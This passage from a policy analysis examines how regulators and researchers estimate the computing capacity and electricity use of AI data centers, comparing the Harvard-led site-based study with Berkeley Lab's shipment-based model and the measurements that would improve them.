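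Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT capacity, and projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Its computing capacity would more than quadruple with only two-thirds more power.

A rule that applies only above a fixed number of megawatts therefore exempts more computing capacity each year. A site with 20 MW of IT capacity has about 15,700 H100-equivalents if it uses H100s and 24,000 if it uses B200s, and it would have almost 46,000 with the mix projected for Omaha in 2028. A company that replaces its chips within its approved demand could double the site's computing capacity without any change to the utility's file. A regulator could avoid this problem by setting the threshold in H100-equivalents, or by lowering the megawatt threshold every year or two.

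### AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency

The calculation assumes that AI chips fill the building. If the site is an ordinary cloud data center or a cryptocurrency mine, its AI computing capacity could be close to zero.

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, had power capacities for 403 large data centers. They excluded cryptocurrency mines but couldn't separate sites that specialize in AI from those that run general cloud services. The sites have a total capacity of about 16.1 GW. Converting all of it with the central values for PUE and chip type would give almost 15 million H100-equivalents, far too many for a group that includes so much ordinary cloud computing.

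Floor area can roughly indicate whether a site is used for AI. The 403 sites average about 1,600 W per square meter, and Guidi and colleagues note that newer AI buildings can have a much higher power density. At the average density, a 100 MW site would need 62,500 square meters. If it had only 20,000, it would more likely be used for AI than for ordinary cloud services. A cryptocurrency mine can be just as dense, so the investigator would still need other signs, such as backup generators, to tell the two apart.

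### Training a model or serving users

The same chips can train a new AI model or run an existing one for users (inference). The difference could matter to a regulator who wants to know whether a company is developing a more capable system, but it doesn't affect the size of the connection.

Whether a site is used for training or inference probably affects how much electricity it uses. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80 percent of their computing capability during training but only 20 percent during inference in 2030, and that an idle server still draws 20 percent of its rated power. If power use rises in a straight line from idle to full, a training server would average 84 percent of its rated power and an inference server 36 percent. Two sites with identical chips could therefore differ in electricity use by a factor of more than two. An investigator who estimated the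 number of chips from annual energy use might miss more than half of those at the inference site.

In principle, training and inference should also differ in how their power demand varies over time. During a large training run, a site's demand can stay high for weeks but dip for seconds at a time when thousands of chips, working in step, pause to exchange results. Demand for inference should rise and fall with users' waking hours. But hourly meter readings average out the brief dips, and batteries can smooth them before they reach the meter. A company can also use its inference chips for training at night, which would flatten the daily cycle.

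There is little public evidence for telling the two apart this way. Guidi and colleagues note that training, inference and business computing have different load patterns, but they worked with annual averages and had no measured patterns to compare. The modeling they cite estimates average demand at 48 to 58 percent of a site's capacity for conventional servers and 62 to 75 percent for AI training. A site that averages 70 percent might therefore be training models, but these figures are modeled rather than measured, and a busy mine could average more.

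The utility has the hourly readings and, in Texas, ERCOT has live measurements, but neither normally publishes them for individual customers. Only the data center's operator, or a tenant that runs its own machines, is likely to know how much power each server used and which jobs it ran. A regulator that needed to distinguish training from inference would do better to ask for the job records than to analyze the site's electricity use.

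### Installed chips and chips in use

A site can also have far more chips than it uses at any moment. *From Chips to Grids*, a report by the European think tank interface, puts typical use of AI hardware at 30 to 40 percent in clusters shared by several clients. Cooling and networking keep running while chips sit idle, so electricity use doesn't fall in proportion. The think tank also points out that a site can report an excellent PUE while its chips do little useful work.

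Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, so an investigator can estimate a site's capacity from its metered electricity use. If a site averages 45 MW over a year, its capacity is probably between 56 and 75 MW, assuming it was fully equipped from the start. A regulator would usually want the higher figure, because the owner could use the idle chips without asking the utility for more power.

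### How the Harvard study reached 82 TWh

The study by Guidi and colleagues shows how much an estimate can depend on this kind of assumption. The Harvard-led team started with 675 sites listed by Baxtel, a commercial data provider, and verified them with satellite images and building maps. It kept the 403 whose floor area it could establish. Baxtel had power capacities for 397 of these, and the team estimated the other six with a statistical model. The average capacity was 39.9 MW per site, including cooling.

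If the 403 sites had run at full power for a year, they would have used 403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 141 TWh. The study's central estimate for May 2024 to April 2025 is 82 TWh, or 58 percent of that. The researchers assumed this percentage rather than measuring it, and they also tried values from 48 to 70 percent, which give the published range of 68 to 99 TWh.

The team chose 58 percent partly because the modeling mentioned above gives that figure for conventional servers when it starts from the most power those servers draw in practice rather than the manufacturer's rating. The team also calculated the figure separately from typical PUE values in different climates and got 59 percent. But this check assumes builders install 30 percent more capacity than they expect to need. With a margin of 20 percent, it would have given 64 percent. The check shows that 58 percent is plausible,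 but it can't rule out a figure several points higher.

Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) quotes an email to the radio station WBUR from Can Hankendi, a data center researcher at Boston University who wasn't involved in the study. He called its assumptions reasonable and wrote that the estimates, despite some inaccuracy, give "some ballpark numbers to start from". In the same article, lead author Gianluca Guidi called the total a floor. That is probably true for the whole industry, because the study left out 272 candidate sites, but not necessarily for the 403 sites it covered, which is why the preprint doesn't call its totals a formal lower bound.

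Electricity sales don't show whether the 58 percent figure is right either. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* reports that the study's 142 Virginia sites used the equivalent of 15.5 percent of the electricity sold in the state in 2024, whereas Dominion puts data centers at 28 percent of its Virginia subsidiary's sales last year. Dominion's figure covers a different period, includes smaller data centers and counts only its own customers, so the two shares could differ even if 58 percent were exactly right.

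### Berkeley Lab's estimate from equipment shipments

Smith and colleagues estimate electricity use by starting with computers instead of buildings. They take market researchers' figures for shipments of servers and AI chips, estimate how many are still in service, multiply by average power use, and add cooling and other losses. They estimate that all US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mines, used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030. Combining all their uncertainties gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh for 2030.

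In this model, the estimate depends more on how heavily the chips are used than on how many there are. Cutting forecast shipments of AI chips by 15 percent lowers the 2030 estimate to 578 TWh, and shortening the chips' average life from five years to four lowers it to 590 TWh. Assuming that inference servers are busier and use more power when idle raises the estimate by 133 TWh, to 782 TWh, with no extra chips. An analyst who saw that increase in national statistics could easily mistake it for millions of undeclared chips.

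The shipment data also have problems. Market researchers often calculate the number of chips by dividing estimated revenue by an average price. Some forecasts of 2030 shipments fell by as much as half from one edition to the next, partly because the industry was moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Smith and colleagues also count all custom AI chips shipped worldwide, such as Google's, as if they were in the United States, because they have no data on how many go elsewhere.

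In *AI data center energy in 2026*, a comparison of forecasts, Mytton considers the previous edition of this model the best technical baseline for US demand. The model is much less useful for finding a particular site, because shipment totals don't show where the chips went. The Harvard method can locate a building but can't show what is inside.

### The measurements that would improve both estimates

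Each site's annual electricity use and highest hourly demand would do the most to correct the Harvard study's estimates. Annual use gives average demand, which can be divided by the highest demand to show how steadily the site runs. Comparing the highest demand with Baxtel's capacity figure would show how much of the building is in use. Data for every one of the 403 sites wouldn't be necessary. A utility with dozens of data centers could publish their combined average demand as a percentage of their combined capacity without revealing any one customer's figure. Separate totals for AI and other sites would be even more useful.

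Berkeley Lab would gain more from measurements inside data centers of how much power servers use during training, during inference and while idle. These would replace the assumptions behind its largest single uncertainty. It also needs to know how many chips are installed in the United States and when companies retire them. EIA's proposed survey could supply the electricity totals, but unless EIA adds questions about chips, the survey wouldn't show whether a site's annual consumption came from a small number of busy chips or a larger number of idle ones.
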